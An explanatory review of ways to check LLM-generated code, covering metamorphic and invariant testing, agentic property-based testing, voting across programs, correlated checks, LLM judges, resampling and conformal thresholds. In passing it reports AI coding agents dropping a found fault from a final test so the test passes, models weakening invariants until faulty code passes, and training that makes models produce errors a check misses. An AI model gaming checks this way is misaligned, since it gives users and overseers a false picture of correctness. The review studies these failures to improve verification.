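False relations are easier to remove if the tester has a version of the program known to work. Akhond and Uddin (2025), in *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, use relations to turn existing tests into new ones. If a function squares its input, for example, doubling the input must multiply the output by four, so a test for 3 also supplies a test for 6. In one case their tool, CodeMetaAgent, turned four tests into 15 and raised coverage from about 85% to 97%. It runs the new tests on the benchmark's own solution and rejects any that fail.

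*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with invariants, which are conditions that must hold whenever a program reaches a certain point. In a compression library, for example, the bytes already processed plus the bytes remaining must equal the size of the input. The paper's tool, LISA, has a language model write sequences of calls to a library and then add invariants based on the library's documentation. LISA runs each invariant on a reference version of the library and keeps it only if it holds.

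To test LISA, Yang and colleagues put 25 old bugs back into five C libraries. They counted a bug as found if a test passed on the repaired version and failed on the buggy one. LISA found 12. CITYWALK, which has a language model write ordinary tests, found 3, and OSS-Fuzz's fuzzing programs found 2. One of the bugs LISA found made the SQLite database return 2 for the expression "0 OR 2" instead of 1, meaning true. The bug didn't cause a crash, so fuzzing for crashes would have missed it.

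The same filter would be risky on newly generated code. When an invariant fails on the reference version, LISA prompts the model up to five times to repair, weaken or remove it. If the only version is the faulty one, a true invariant fails too, and the model may weaken it until the faulty code passes. LISA reports an invariant that still fails after five attempts as a possible bug for a person to check. LISA can also miss bugs that violate only an unwritten convention, because it takes its invariants mainly from documentation.

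### How many reported violations are real?

Coding agents can now do property-based testing from start to finish. They read the code and its documentation, choose properties, write and run the tests, and decide whether each failure is a bug. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent of this kind, built on Claude Opus 4.1, on 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. The researchers had the model score all the reports, then reviewed 50 drawn at random from the top 80% by score. They judged 28 of the 50 (56%) valid, and 16 (32%) both valid and worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with the maximum score on an improved scale, 18 were valid.

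One valid report concerned NumPy, a widely used numerical library. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative ones, and the maintainers accepted a fix. Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent tested whether the date always fell on a Sunday and found that it sometimes didn't when the function used the older Julian calendar. The maintainers agreed that this was confusing but replied that the function behaved as intended, because the calendars differ. Although Easter is always a Sunday, the function wasn't meant to return a Sunday in every case.

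Naziri and colleagues gave a newer model, Claude Opus 5, much the same instructions and tested ten programs, including databases and compilers. Metamorphic relations were the main check in 21% of the agent's tests. One relation, for the job scheduler cron, is that "@weekly" and "0 0 * * 0" must produce the same schedule. Another 54% of tests checked a condition on a single result, and 19% compared the result with another implementation's.

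Two of the researchers examined 30 of the 627 distinct failures from these tests and judged 9 (30%) to be real. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. In a separate search for bugs, a language model discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining case before reporting it. Of 180 reports, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, with 68 awaiting a decision. Maintainers had therefore confirmed 97% of the reports they had answered, but those reports had already been heavily filtered. Crashes and hangs made up 24 of the 180. The rest were wrong results, which a tester can detect only by comparing them with something else.

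These programs are mature and heavily tested, so real faults are rare and false alarms make up a large share of the failures. In newly generated code, more of the failures would probably be real, but the agent would have less documentation to draw properties from. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 78% of the properties were stated in documentation, while a new program often comes with only the request. An agent that takes its properties from the code instead can copy the code's mistakes into them, as it can with the expected results in ordinary tests.

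An agent can also find a fault and then stop testing for it. While testing a function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the agent found and reported that certain calls failed, but its final test no longer generated those calls. Anyone who ran that test without reading the report would have seen it pass.

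## What does agreement between several programs or several checks prove?

An ordinary metamorphic relation concerns one particular program, and someone has to find it. When a language model writes the code, one relation fits nearly every request: if two prompts mean the same thing, the programs written from them should behave the same way. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, built a check on this idea:

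1. Generate a program from the original request.
2. Ask a language model to paraphrase the description several times, leaving the function's name, inputs and examples unchanged, and generate a program from each paraphrase.
3. Produce up to 20 test inputs by fuzzing, without expected results.
4. Run every program on these inputs. Flag the original program if more than half of the others differ from it on at least one input.

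The experiment used GPT-4 on HumanEval, so its numbers are dated. GPT-4 got 24 of the 164 programs wrong. With five paraphrases, the check flagged 18 of those 24 (75%) and 12 of the 140 correct programs (8.6%). A later test with GPT-4o gave similar rates, 70.6% and 6.1%. Repeating the original wording five times instead of paraphrasing it caught only 58.3% of GPT-4's wrong programs. When any difference was enough to flag a program, the check caught 83.3% of the wrong programs but also flagged 22.1% of the correct ones.

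One false alarm involved a task much like Lahiri's example about removing duplicates. The HumanEval task was to remove all elements that occur more than once. The paraphrases used the words "repeating integers" or "duplicate integers" for what to remove, which many people would take to mean keeping one copy of each. The programs written from the paraphrases were wrong, and they outvoted the correct one. In one of the misses, the task was to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. The paraphrases were almost identical to the original, and all the programs had the same error.

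### What a disagreement proves

Suppose a request allows only one correct output for each input. If two programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, derive a bound from this. Let *e* be the chance that a program the model writes for the request is wrong on a randomly chosen input, and let *d* be the chance that two such programs, written separately, return different outputs for that input. The outputs can differ only if the first program is wrong or the second one is, so:

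*d* ≤ *e* + *e*, and therefore *e* ≥ *d*/2

If a model's programs disagree 10% of the time, they are wrong at least 5% of the time. But there is no matching upper bound, because programs that agree may share a mistake. The list task shows this. Suppose some of a model's programs count positions from 0 and the rest count from 1, and the input is [5, 8, 7, 1]:

| Programs that count from 1 | Chance that two programs disagree | Lower bound on the error rate | Actual error rate |
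|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 32% | 16% | 20% |
| 80% | 32% | 16% | 80% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chance of disagreement is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 in both the second and third rows, so you cannot tell these two cases apart by comparing the programs.

Running more comparisons doesn't put a limit on *e*. If 1,000 comparisons, each with two new programs and a new input, find no difference, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that *d* is below about 0.3%.

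Valentin and colleagues describe the method as having no false positives. This is true of the model's programs for a task taken together, but a user usually wants to know whether one particular program is right. If nine programs are right and one is wrong, the disagreement correctly shows that there is an error, but the user's program is probably fine. In Wang and Zhu's false alarms, too, the program they were checking was right and at least one other was wrong.

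The bound also fails if a request allows several correct outputs. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "return a positive element of a given list", for which two correct programs can return different numbers. Even in programming contests, about 30% of problems have more than one correct output, according to a count the paper cites.

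If the request is ambiguous, each program may follow a reasonable reading of it. The disagreement then gives the user a specific question to answer. Someone who has never thought about whether positions start at 0 or 1 can probably say if [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12 or 1.

### How many errors disagreement reveals

Valentin and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval and on 426 hand-checked MBPP tasks. Sixteen models each wrote ten programs per task, and a tool ran the programs on about 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmark's own. A task counted as having an error if any program's output differed from that of the benchmark's solution. On average, the programs disagreed with each other in 66% of the tasks with errors on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP.

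The average hides large differences between models. These are some of the HumanEval results, where the error rate is the average share of wrong outputs:

| Model | Tasks with errors where programs disagreed | Error rate, all tasks | Error rate, tasks without disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
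| Claude 4 Sonnet | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

Agreement was strong evidence of correctness for Llama 3.1 8B but almost none for Claude 4 Opus, whose error rate was about the same when its programs agreed as it was overall. When Claude 4 Opus was wrong, all ten of its programs tended to be wrong in the same way. Its low error rate doesn't by itself explain this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro made about as few errors and its programs disagreed much more often. Some of the undetected errors may also be faults in the benchmark's solutions, because ten correct programs that agree with each other would all differ from a faulty solution.

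Writing more programs reveals more errors, but each added program helps less. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, disagreement revealed 33% of errors with two programs, 70% with ten and 82% with fifty. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the share on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Running the programs on 100 times as many inputs increased it only from 68% to 74%. All the programs probably share most of the remaining errors, and more inputs can't reveal shared errors.

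### Do separately written programs make separate mistakes?

In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write their own versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority's output. Engineers hoped that this voting would make software more reliable. If three versions each failed on 10% of inputs, and their failures were independent, at least two would fail together on only 2.8% of inputs.

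*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version ran on a million tests, according to Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even people who work separately can find the same parts of a problem difficult.

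Programs written by language models have more in common than that, because one model may write all of them, and different models learn from much of the same public code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, as a team would before putting a program into a vote.

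They then compared the programs' failures in pairs. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, independent failures would overlap on *F*₁*F*₂/*T* tests on average. Two programs that each fail two tests out of ten should therefore share 0.4 failures on average. If they fail the same two tests, the overlap is 3 standard deviations above that average, the most possible with ten tests. On ordinary tests, the overlap averaged 2.04 standard deviations above the expected value, and about 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On boundary cases, such as the largest allowed input, about 72% of pairs did.

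Part of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, which the calculation does not account for. Two programs can fail the same hard test for unrelated reasons. Whether the reasons are related matters for understanding the failures, but the vote is wrong in both cases.

Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much it would have risen if failures had been independent. The table gives the share of that possible gain that voting achieved:

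| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |
| In the same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| In different languages | 44% | 44% |
| From the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From different styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Using different models helps much more than rewording the prompt, but voting still achieved less than half of the possible gain. The choice of models also matters. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, and votes that combined them achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But no pair of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, and combining it with GPT-4.1-mini gave 0.97. Someone with access to a much better model is therefore better off using it to write the code and using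 the weaker ones, if at all, to look for disagreements.

Failures that look different can also have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 partly correct programs by hand. For one problem, which involved checking whether values on a grid are connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs had the same fault. They used totals such as the size of the grid and ignored where the values were. Their outputs would often disagree, which might suggest that the programs had failed independently.

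The study left out the largest models, and stronger models tended to fail in more distinctive ways. But contest problems have precise descriptions and one right answer, while everyday requests leave more room for every model to misread them in the same way.

### Getting more from the comparison

One way to learn more from a large set of programs is to look at how they divide into groups. In *Code-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) have a model write 100 programs for a request, then run them on up to 20 inputs. About half the inputs are boundary cases, such as zero or an empty list, and a language model suggests the rest. For each pair of programs, the tool records the share of inputs on which they behave the same way. It then combines these shares into an entropy, which is 0 if all the programs behave alike and 1 if no two behave alike on any input.

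The full calculation uses the eigenvalues of the table of shares. It becomes simple if the programs form groups that always agree internally and never agree with each other. If *s* is each group's share of the *N* programs, then:

entropy = −Σ *s* ln *s* / ln *N*

If 80 of 100 programs count from 0 and 20 count from 1, the entropy is about 0.11. It is the same if 80 count from 1 and 20 count from 0, so entropy, like the disagreement rate, doesn't show which group is correct.

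Ren and colleagues used the score to predict whether at least one of the 100 programs would pass the benchmark's tests. Across eight models, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.92 on HumanEval and 0.79 to 0.90 on MBPP, usually better than comparing the programs' text. Each request gets a single score, so the score can't be used to choose among its programs. To choose one, the researchers took the program whose behaviour was most central in the set. On tasks with at least one correct program, this choice was often right more than 80% of the time. In a separate test, the AUROC was 0.78 with 100 programs, 0.77 with 25 and 0.64 with five.

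One HumanEval task asks for the even digits between two numbers, which can only be 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B wrote programs that returned even numbers, including 10 and 12. The example in the request ran from 2 to 8, so it fitted both readings. The programs agreed almost completely, with an entropy of 0.05, but none of them passed.

Similar programs can also be counted as disagreeing. For the task of counting numbers that start or end with 1, a model wrote similar programs that checked every number in turn. Their logic was correct, but they ran out of time on large inputs. Code-MUE counts two timeouts as a disagreement, so the entropy was high.

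Dai and colleagues take a different approach, which they call semantic triangulation. They change the task so that solving it requires a different algorithm, then check whether solutions to the two tasks fit together. One such change is to reverse the task. If the original is to square a whole number, the reversed task is to list every whole number with a given square. A correct program turns 3 into 9, and a correct inverse turns 9 into −3 and 3. The tool checks on sample inputs that:

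- the inverse's list contains the original input;
- the program returns the same output for every number on that list;
- the inverse never lists the same number for two different outputs.

Suppose a program that should square its input doubles it instead, turning 3 into 6. It fails the check with a correct inverse, because no whole number has the square 6. It would pass only if the inverse halved numbers, which would be a strange mistake for a program meant to compute square roots.

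A mistake shared by many programs can win a vote. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct, 40% share one mistake, and four other mistakes account for 10% each. Two randomly chosen programs behave alike with probability 0.2² + 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.24, and both are correct with probability 0.2² = 0.04. If the two agree, they are therefore correct only about 17% of the time, compared with 20% for a single program chosen at random.

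Now suppose the reversed task is equally hard, but the most common mistake in each task corresponds to one of the rare mistakes in the other. The chance of a match falls to 0.2² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1² = 0.15, so a matching program is correct 27% of the time. Dai and colleagues prove a general version of this result under assumptions about how models make mistakes.

They tested the method on 175 LiveCodeBench problems with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that matched a solution to the changed task was about 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that passed the best competing check. Translating the problem into Chinese, their version of Wang and Zhu's paraphrasing, helped little. The tool does not always choose a program, but when it did, it was right about 7 percentage points more often than a rule that accepts only behaviour shared by at least half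 of the programs. In one case, it found the correct program although only 7% of GPT-4o's attempts were correct and 23% made the same mistake. It took 2.5 times as long as a simple vote and used 4.9 times as many tokens.

The method assumes the request is unambiguous. If a model counts positions from 1 in both versions of the list task, the two solutions will match even if the user meant to count from 0. Shared errors caused 17% of the tool's failures, often because the model solved the reversed task by writing a program for the original task and using it inside the inverse. Another 51% occurred because the model couldn't solve the changed task, in which case the tool usually just makes no choice. Some tasks are also hard to reverse. For example, a function that returns yes or no may have far too many inputs to list for each answer.

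### Combining different kinds of check

Shared mistakes limit combinations of checks in the same way. Suppose a user accepts a program only if both a set of generated tests and a model judge pass it, and each of them passes a share *b* of wrong programs. If their errors were independent, both would pass *b*² of the wrong programs. If their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is:

P(both pass | wrong) = *b*² + ρ*b*(1 − *b*)

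To see why, record a 1 when a check passes a wrong program and a 0 when it rejects one. Each record has mean *b* and variance *b*(1 − *b*), so their covariance is ρ*b*(1 − *b*). The chance that both checks pass a wrong program is the product of the means plus the covariance, or *b*² + ρ*b*(1 − *b*).

The table uses *b* = 0.2 and assumes that each check passes 95% of correct programs, with the same correlation. The last column gives the chance that a program is correct after passing both checks, if it was 80% beforehand:

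| Correlation ρ | Wrong programs that pass both | Correct programs that pass both | Chance of correctness after passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 93% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 95.0% |

At ρ = 1 the second check adds nothing. The correlation can also be negative if each check tends to catch the wrong programs that the other misses. At ρ = −0.25, no wrong program would pass both. In the list task, for example, a test on [0] catches the program that starts its total at 5, which all three metamorphic relations miss. The test misses the program that counts from 1, but two of the relations catch it.

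Adding more checks doesn't catch a mistake that all the checks share. Suppose 10% of wrong programs come from a misreading that every check shares, and each check independently passes one in nine of the other wrong programs. Each check then passes 20% of wrong programs. Two checks together pass 11.1%, and ten pass just over 10%. If the checks' errors were all independent, ten checks with the same 20% rate would together pass about one wrong program in ten million.

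A user can make the checks less likely to share mistakes by giving them different sources for what the program should do. If one model writes the program, the tests and the verdict from the same sentence, a single misreading can affect all three. Showing the code to the model that writes the tests probably makes shared mistakes even more likely. An example supplied by the user, such as [5, 8, 7, 1] giving 12, doesn't depend on the model's reading of the sentence, so it can reveal a mistake that the program, the tests and the verdict share.

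There is little direct evidence on how much the errors of tests, judges and probes overlap. Studies usually report each check's accuracy separately, which leaves ρ unknown. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) instead applied several checks to the same programs. They had a small model make 2,700 attempts to repair 30 HumanEval programs, then assessed every attempt using the model's own declaration, three model judges and a set of executable tests. They measured the overlap only among wrong programs, because two good checks agree on most programs simply by being right. They report that the overlap changes with the cutoff for passing, so a pair of checks has no single ρ. Their judges were small, old models, and current ones may give different figures.

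Other evidence is indirect. PROBE and UTBoost each added tests to SWE-bench, and the two sets of tests mostly rejected different patches, though some of those rejections may have been mistaken. Farrag's judges found faults that tests missed, so using a judge alongside a test suite can reveal more faults.

The evidence on judges and probes is mixed. The probes that Campos and colleagues fitted could catch some of a model's wrong verdicts, but the directions in Lu's experiment, which didn't involve code, tended to match the model's confident errors.

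A team can estimate the correlation between its own checks by running them on a set of programs it knows are wrong. Suppose the tests pass 40 of 200 such programs, the judge passes 40, and 24 programs (12%) pass both. Then ρ is 0.5. The programs should contain mistakes that models really made. Mutants of a correct program would probably give too low an estimate, because they leave out the misreadings that a program and its checks are most likely to share.

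## Does a check's measured error rate hold for the next model or the next program?

A measured error rate describes how a check performed on one set of programs. People usually assume the rate holds for other programs, often written by a newer model, and many also use the check to choose or improve the code. Either practice can make the actual rate differ from the measured one. Probes lost much of their advantage when the programming language changed, and the error rates of model judges can shift even when the judge, prompt and tasks stay the same.

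### Judges and stronger coding agents

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (September 2026), Li kept the judges fixed and varied the coding agent. The patches came from 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. All 35 used mini-SWE-agent, a simple framework for coding agents, but they differed in model, settings or framework version. The weakest agent resolved 20.0% of the study's 250 issues, and the strongest resolved 77.6%.

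Three judges read the repository's name, the issue and the patch. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through, so Li reports its results separately. The table shows how widely each judge's false acceptance rate varied between agents:

| Judge | Median false acceptance | Lowest and highest agent | Median false rejection | Correlation with agent's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% and 95.0% | 9.6% | 0.83 |
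| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% and 90.0% | 13.1% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% and 69.0% | 22.2% | 0.87 |

Strong agents fail on different issues from weak ones, and some issues may be harder to judge, so Li compared how often a judge accepted an agent's failed patches with how often it accepted other agents' failed patches for the same issues. The last column is the rank correlation between this difference and the share of issues the agent resolved. It averages 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted correct patches from the stronger half more often, but by a smaller margin, so they were worse at telling right patches from wrong ones when the agent was strong.

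The pattern recurred with eight configurations of OpenHands, another agent framework, where the mean correlation was 0.94. That follow-up used the same judges and the same 250 issues, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for other tasks.

This is an association, because the agents differed in model, date and budget as well as ability, and nobody has varied ability alone. One plausible explanation is that stronger agents make subtler mistakes. Another is that they describe their work more persuasively, but the judges in the main experiment didn't see the agents' messages. Li also tested the messages' effect by adding each agent's final message to the judge's prompt for 21 agents and 100 issues. False acceptance changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

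Some of the "wrong" patches may have been correct but failed an unfair test. To estimate how many, Li gave GPT-5.5 a sample of 489 patches, each with the issue, the reference patch and the tests, but without the test results or the judges' verdicts. GPT-5.5's verdict differed from the test result for 41 of the 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted (23%), and for 86 of the 175 passing patches that most judges had rejected (49%). Where all three judges had agreed with the tests, its verdict differed for about 3% of patches.

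Adjusting for these disputes lowered the judges' average false acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 points. Disputes about accepted failures were no more common for stronger agents, so they don't explain the link with ability. Label errors therefore seem to account for only a small part of the judges' false acceptances. But GPT-5.5 may share the judges' mistakes, and no person had yet checked the labels.

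An agent's habits can also change a judge's error rate. Li also studied customer-service conversations, where the official score depends on whether the agent left the database in the right state. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's official score was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated it 17.8 points higher. The agents' instructions forbade them to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o about once every two successful conversations. The official score ignores the rule, but when GPT-6 Sol rejected Claude's successful conversations, it cited the rule almost a third of the time. Those rejections were mistakes only if the user doesn't care about the rule.

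### Correcting with the old version's error rates

If a team knows how often a judge errs, it can try to correct for the errors. Let *p* be the share of an agent's patches that are correct, *a* the share of correct patches the judge accepts, and *b* its false acceptance rate. The judge then accepts a share *q* of all patches:

*q* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Solving for *p* gives the corrected success rate:

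*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

The difference *a* − *b* is called *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts wrong patches as often as correct ones.

The correction is appealing because an uncorrected judge understates real improvements. With *J* = 0.25, a 20-point improvement in the true success rate raises the judge's acceptance rate by only 5 points. Dividing by *J* recovers the 20 points, as long as *a* and *b* are the same for both versions.

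Suppose instead that the old and new versions both get 70% of patches right. For the old version, the judge accepts 85% of correct patches and 60% of wrong ones, so *J* is 0.25 and *q* is 77.5%. The new version's mistakes are more convincing, and the judge accepts 70% of them, which raises *q* to 80.5%. Without a correction, the team sees a false improvement of 3 points. Correcting with the old version's rates gives the new version a success rate of (0.805 − 0.60) / 0.25 = 82%, which increases the false improvement to 12 points.

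In general, if the judge's rates for the new version are *a*′ and *b*′, the corrected estimate is wrong by:

[*p*(*a*′ − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(*b*′ − *b*)] / *J*

The top line is the error that comes from the change of version. The correction removes the shrinkage but enlarges this error by dividing it by *J*. When two versions are close in quality, there is little shrinkage to remove, so the correction adds more error than it removes.

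Li tested this on 20 pairs of versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, with three judges. Without the correction, the judges' estimates of the difference between two versions were wrong by 3.8 points on average. Correcting with the old version's rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons. In 35% of the comparisons, the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%. *J* was typically between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the judge.

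Dividing by a small *J* also magnifies sampling error, but this explains only part of the increase in error. The correction multiplied the average error by about 1.7 in simulations where the judge's errors depended on the issue but not on the version, and by 5.2 in the real data. The increase also varies between judges. For Claude Opus 5.5, on the patches it had judged before the outage, the correction raised the average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

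Even 3.8 points is a lot when versions perform similarly. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a higher effort setting in a newer version of the framework lowered its measured success rate by 0.4 points, but estimates from two of the judges showed improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

Li recommends getting reliable labels for both versions on a random sample of tasks, for example by running the tests. The judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can then make the estimate more precise, but in this study, with 80 labelled issues, they narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the difference only from 14.9 to 14.2 points.

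### Sampling until a program passes

Many systems generate programs until one passes a check. Let *p* now be the chance that an attempt is correct, with *a* and *b* again the check's acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs. A rejection changes nothing about the next attempt. However many attempts the system makes, the share of wrong programs among those it accepts is therefore the same as after a single attempt:

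(1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table uses a fairly good check, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1:

| Attempts that are correct | First attempt passes | At least one of ten passes | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 50% | 55% | over 99.9% | 9% |
| 10% | 19% | 88% | 47% |
| 1% | 11% | 68% | 91% |

With ten attempts, a model that is right only 1% of the time produces an accepted program for most tasks, but about nine in ten of those programs are wrong. If the check also rejects half of the correct programs, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from 47% to 64% in the third row. A model that always counts list positions from 1 never solves the list task, so every program a check accepts from it is wrong.

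For *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had a range of models write programs for HumanEval, in most cases at least 200 per task, and used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the check. They then ran the accepted programs on HumanEval+'s much larger test suite. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, several models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

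Those models are now very old, but the condition behind the result applies to any pair of models. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, extra attempts by the weak model can't close the gap. In the third row of the table, 53% of accepted programs are correct, so a model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt will do better however many attempts the weak model makes.

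The wrong share stays fixed only for a single task or for tasks of equal difficulty. When difficulty varies, it grows with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks finish early and the hard ones remain. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues treat 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. They assume that the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these figures, the formula gives:

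| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct program accepted | Tasks with a wrong program accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 21% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 24% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 28% |

The second attempt adds more correct programs than wrong ones, but the third adds 2.8 points of correct programs and 3.9 points of wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even if generating programs is free. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, when the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models tested this way.

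### Revising and training against a check

Coding agents usually revise a rejected program instead of starting again, and a revision can break code that was already correct. In the repair experiment by Gao and colleagues, a small model had to revise each program three times, whether or not it needed changing. When the model saw up-to-date test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision and 67.3% after the second. However, 84.7% had been correct at some point.

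Whether another revision helps depends on what share of the programs is already correct. If a revision fixes 40% of wrong programs and breaks 10% of correct ones, it breaks more programs than it fixes, on average, when more than 80% were correct beforehand.

An outdated test report is especially harmful. Gao and colleagues gave a larger model correct programs to revise. It broke 4 of 135 when given current test results, and 34 of 135 when given a failure report from an earlier, wrong version. In one case, a revision had corrected a program that shifts letters through the alphabet by changing the shift from 12 to 4, and the old report led the model to change it back.

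A pass therefore applies only to the version of the code that the check examined. Gao and colleagues tried a system that kept the last accepted version and replaced it only if the revision passed further tests. The system broke none of the programs that started out correct, but it repaired fewer of the wrong ones.

Repeated sampling doesn't change the mistakes a model tends to make, so the check's false acceptance rate for a given task stays the same. Training a model to satisfy the check can raise that rate, because training rewards every program that passes, including the wrong ones, and the model can learn to make the mistakes that the check misses. Suppose a model is right half the time, and training raises the false acceptance rate *b* from 0.1 to 0.4. The share of programs that pass rises from 55% to 70% even though the model is correct no more often than before, and the share of accepted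 programs that are wrong rises from 9% to 29%.

Li cites research showing that when developers optimise a model against a fixed automatic score, the score can keep rising after true quality has started to fall. Li also cites evidence that training a model on human feedback can make people accept more of its wrong answers. Revising code against a check can have a similar effect without any training. After one agent revised its patches using generated tests, more of the patches that passed those tests failed the hidden tests. A team that trains or revises against one check therefore needs a different check to measure the result.

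### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Some methods use a check's score to decide when to withhold a program, and come with a proof about how often the remaining programs are wrong. Statisticians call this selective prediction. Conformal risk control is a closely related family of methods. A typical version works like this:

1. Choose a target, such as at most 10% wrong among accepted programs, and a confidence level, such as 90%.
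2. Collect a calibration sample of programs and label each one right or wrong.
3. Start with a very strict threshold for the score, and calculate an upper bound on the share of wrong programs above it.
4. Lower the threshold in steps until the bound exceeds the target, then use the last threshold that met it.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a simple bound for the third step. If *n* calibration programs score above the threshold, and δ is one minus the confidence level, the bound is:

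observed share of wrong programs + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

Suppose 400 programs score above the threshold and 12 of them (3%) are wrong. At 90% confidence, the bound is 3% + 6.1% = 9.1%, which meets the target of 10%. With only 100 programs and 3 wrong, the share is the same but the bound is 15.2%, so the threshold fails. Stopping at the first failure matters because a threshold chosen as the best of many might have passed by luck.

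The method uses a calibration sample to set its threshold for accepting programs. If new programs come from the same source as that sample, there is at least a 90% chance that the sample gives a threshold at which no more than 10% of accepted programs are wrong in the long run. An unlucky sample can give a threshold that misses this target.

If a model's share of wrong programs is above the target for released programs, any method that meets the target must withhold some programs. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are wrong and the target is 10%. Even with a perfect score, which lets the method withhold only wrong programs, it must withhold a third of all programs. Out of every 300, it would withhold 100 and release 200, of which 20 would be wrong. In general, if μ is the model's share of wrong programs and α is the target, the method must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all programs.

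### What these methods achieve on code

In *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, Jeong, Kim and Park (2025) applied a calibrated threshold to the average log-probability of each generated program's tokens. To label the programs, they created at least 600 tests per problem by running each benchmark's own solutions on automatically varied inputs.

On the APPS programming problems, 43.1% of GPT-4o's programs were wrong. With a target of at most 30% wrong among accepted programs, the method accepted 33.7% of the programs, and 22.4% of those were wrong. A score that perfectly separated correct programs from wrong ones could have met the target by withholding about 19% of the programs instead of 66%, so the log-probability was a weak guide to correctness. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably solve more of these problems.

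A program counted as right if it passed at least 65% of the tests, which is a lenient standard. The leniency seems to have mattered little on APPS, where the error rates were almost the same under the usual benchmark measure (43.6% before and 22.7% after). Someone who needs a program to work on every input would still want a stricter standard.

A small calibration sample can make the method reject more programs than necessary. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, 20.7% of GPT-4o's programs were wrong, which is below the target of 30%. Yet the method accepted only 16.4% of the programs, probably because there were too few problems to establish that the target was met.

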